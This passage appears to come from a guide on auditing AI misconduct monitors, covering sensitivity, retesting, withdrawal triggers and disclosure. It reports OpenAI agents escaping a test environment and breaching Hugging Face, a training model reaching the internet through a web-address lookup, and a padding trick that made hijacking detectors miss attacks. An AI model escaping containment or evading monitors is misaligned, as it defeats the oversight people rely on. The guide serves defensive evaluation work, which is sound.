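The audit should also record how much traffic the monitor covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, OpenAI acknowledged that the incident began in internal tests where its misconduct monitors were not running. The monitors' sensitivity was therefore zero in those sessions, regardless of how well they performed elsewhere.

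OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this result has been published. The replay covers one known incident, which OpenAI had studied before it strengthened the monitors. It is a good check that the monitors would catch the same behaviour again, but it doesn't estimate their sensitivity to new kinds of behaviour. In a real incident in September, a model in training reached the internet through a system for looking up web addresses, and the monitors detected it within 15 minutes. This is somewhat better evidence, but it is still only one case.

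### When to retest

A change to either the monitor or the system it watches can make the error rates out of date. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that used a commercial AI tool to examine mammograms. A routine update to the mammography software slightly changed how the images looked, and the tool, which hadn't changed, flagged nearly half of them, three times as many as before. A new threshold for the updated images returned the flag rate to normal and kept sensitivity high.

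An update that makes a monitor flag too little is harder to notice than one that makes it flag too much, because no backlog of alerts builds up. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce updates in advance. The buyer should repeat the tests whenever the monitor's underlying model, instructions or threshold changes, and whenever the agents get a new model, new tools or a new kind of work. Keeping a private set of labelled cases makes retesting easier, as long as the buyer regularly adds recent ones.

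Some failures will still appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways its earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines whole sessions. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that staff judged all the misses to be low severity. Counts of the caught and missed actions would have made this claim easier to assess, especially because the test reused failures that had prompted the improvements.

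### Agreed grounds for withdrawal

Before adopting a monitor, buyers should decide what would make them suspend it. Otherwise, once they have paid for the tool and reorganised their work around it, they may find reasons to keep it.

The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that, for example, a fall in sensitivity or a rise in disagreements between the tool and staff could trigger extra sampling, closer monitoring or a temporary suspension. In its illustration, a rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% over two audits leads to a review of the affected cases.

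Such a trigger needs a sample size. With 100 cases in each audit, the rise would be from 3 disagreements to 8, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed. With 1,000 cases, the rise would be from 30 to 80, which would almost never occur by chance. A small audit can still justify a closer look, which takes little effort, but a company that suspends a monitor after every such rise will often be reacting to chance.

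A company can also withdraw a monitor partially. If false alarms increase, it could stop automatic penalties but keep sending flags to reviewers. If sensitivity falls, it could leave the monitor on but should no longer rely on it. If the company let an agent run unsupervised because of the monitor, it should restrict the agent until it has another safeguard, since switching off only the monitor would leave the agent with the same freedom and less oversight.

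### How much evidence is enough?

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that the depth and frequency of audits match the clinical risk. The requirements for an AI monitor should likewise depend on what happens when it flags something and when it misses something.

| Use of the monitor | Most harmful mistake | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Helps researchers find interesting transcripts | Wasted reading time | The vendor's counts and a short local trial |
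| Sends sessions to a reviewer as one of several safeguards | Misses, or too many alerts to read | The minimum report, a silent trial and regular audits of unflagged cases |
| Leads to accusations or automatic bans | False positives | All of the above, an independent test of the false positive rate for each group affected, and a way to appeal |
| Allows a dangerous system to run | Misses | All of the above except appeals, plus evasive attacks, joint tests with the other safeguards and a plan to pause the system |

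The table's requirements depend on how a monitor is used, so the same monitor can need more evidence when its role changes. A university might use a text detector to survey how common AI writing is, correcting the total for errors and accusing nobody. If it later wanted to use the detector in disciplinary cases, the evidence that supported the survey would not be enough. It would need thousands of human-written texts to support a false positive rate of 0.1%, and these should come from students like its own.

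### Does disclosure help people evade monitors?

Vendors may object that a detailed report tells attackers where a monitor is weak, and for some items this is a serious concern. An attacker who reads the specimen report learns that Tidemark misses 29% of unfamiliar attacks but only 7.5% of familiar ones. A published threshold would help anyone who can see the scores.

The objection is much weaker for the number of test cases, the labelling method or the overall error rates, because knowing these doesn't help someone avoid a flag. Secrecy also offers little protection if attackers can try the product themselves. Workado's detector, for example, coloured each sentence by how robotic it sounded, and the company advertised it as a way to find and rewrite passages that would reveal that a text was AI-written.

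A vendor can publish the overall results and give the detailed ones to buyers and independent testers in confidence. Outsiders can't check the detailed results if they are withheld, so the vendor should at least state publicly which results it left out and who has reviewed them.

Publishing a detector's weakness is sometimes better than withholding it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that adding 1,200 characters to the text an attacker plants made two of its detectors miss nearly every attack. The paper discloses this because attackers already control the length of that text and developers need to test for the problem. It releases no other attack tools.

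### Is the testing too expensive?

Thorough testing can be costly, especially when experts have to label thousands of sessions. Running a monitor is expensive too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, and that stricter security has significantly delayed research.

Buyers can share much of the evidence. One independent test can serve every buyer of the same version, so each needs only a local trial. The College encourages hospitals to exchange audit methods and findings, and keeps a register showing which hospitals use the same tool. It also accepts simple manual audits where a hospital lacks the software for larger ones.

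Some checks take almost no effort. Results contradicting Workado's advertisement were already online, and a buyer who asked which texts the 98.3% figure came from would have discovered the problem without running a test.

A small company with a cheap monitor and little at risk shouldn't pay for a study that is unlikely to change its decision. It can use the monitor to suggest cases for review, without penalizing anyone automatically or making claims about how rare misconduct is. But if a company can't afford the evidence needed for a high-stakes use, that is a reason not to use the monitor that way.

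### Is an imperfect monitor better than none?

If a company already runs agents without supervision, a monitor that catches half of the bad sessions may prevent a lot of harm, and requiring a perfect report would delay that benefit. When the monitor is cheap to install and people review its flags, the company can often adopt it immediately and test it in use.

This argument assumes nothing else changes, but people may become less careful once they have a monitor. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in which an AI tool puts urgent brain scans at the top of a radiologist's list. A radiographer notices bleeding in a child's scan but doesn't report it, assuming the tool will flag it. The tool isn't designed for children, and the child waits several hours. Without the tool, the radiographer might have told someone. The hospital then keeps the tool for adults and moves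 every child's scan to the top of the list.

A company may also take more risks because it has a monitor. Suppose that restricted agents would cause 20 bad sessions a year and unrestricted ones would cause 100. The company buys a monitor with a sensitivity of 60% and removes the restrictions. The monitor catches 60 bad sessions, but 40 get through, twice as many as before. To keep that number to 20 or fewer, the monitor would need a sensitivity of at least 80%.

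A company should therefore compare the monitor with what it would do without one, which may be to restrict the agents or not use them at all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI reviews its models and safeguards before each new stage of use, and judges whether the safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. It also says that the Hugging Face incident showed why OpenAI should not rely on isolated test environments alone. A monitor with a known miss rate can be a valuable addition to such an environment, but a company should require much stronger evidence before replacing the environment with the monitor.
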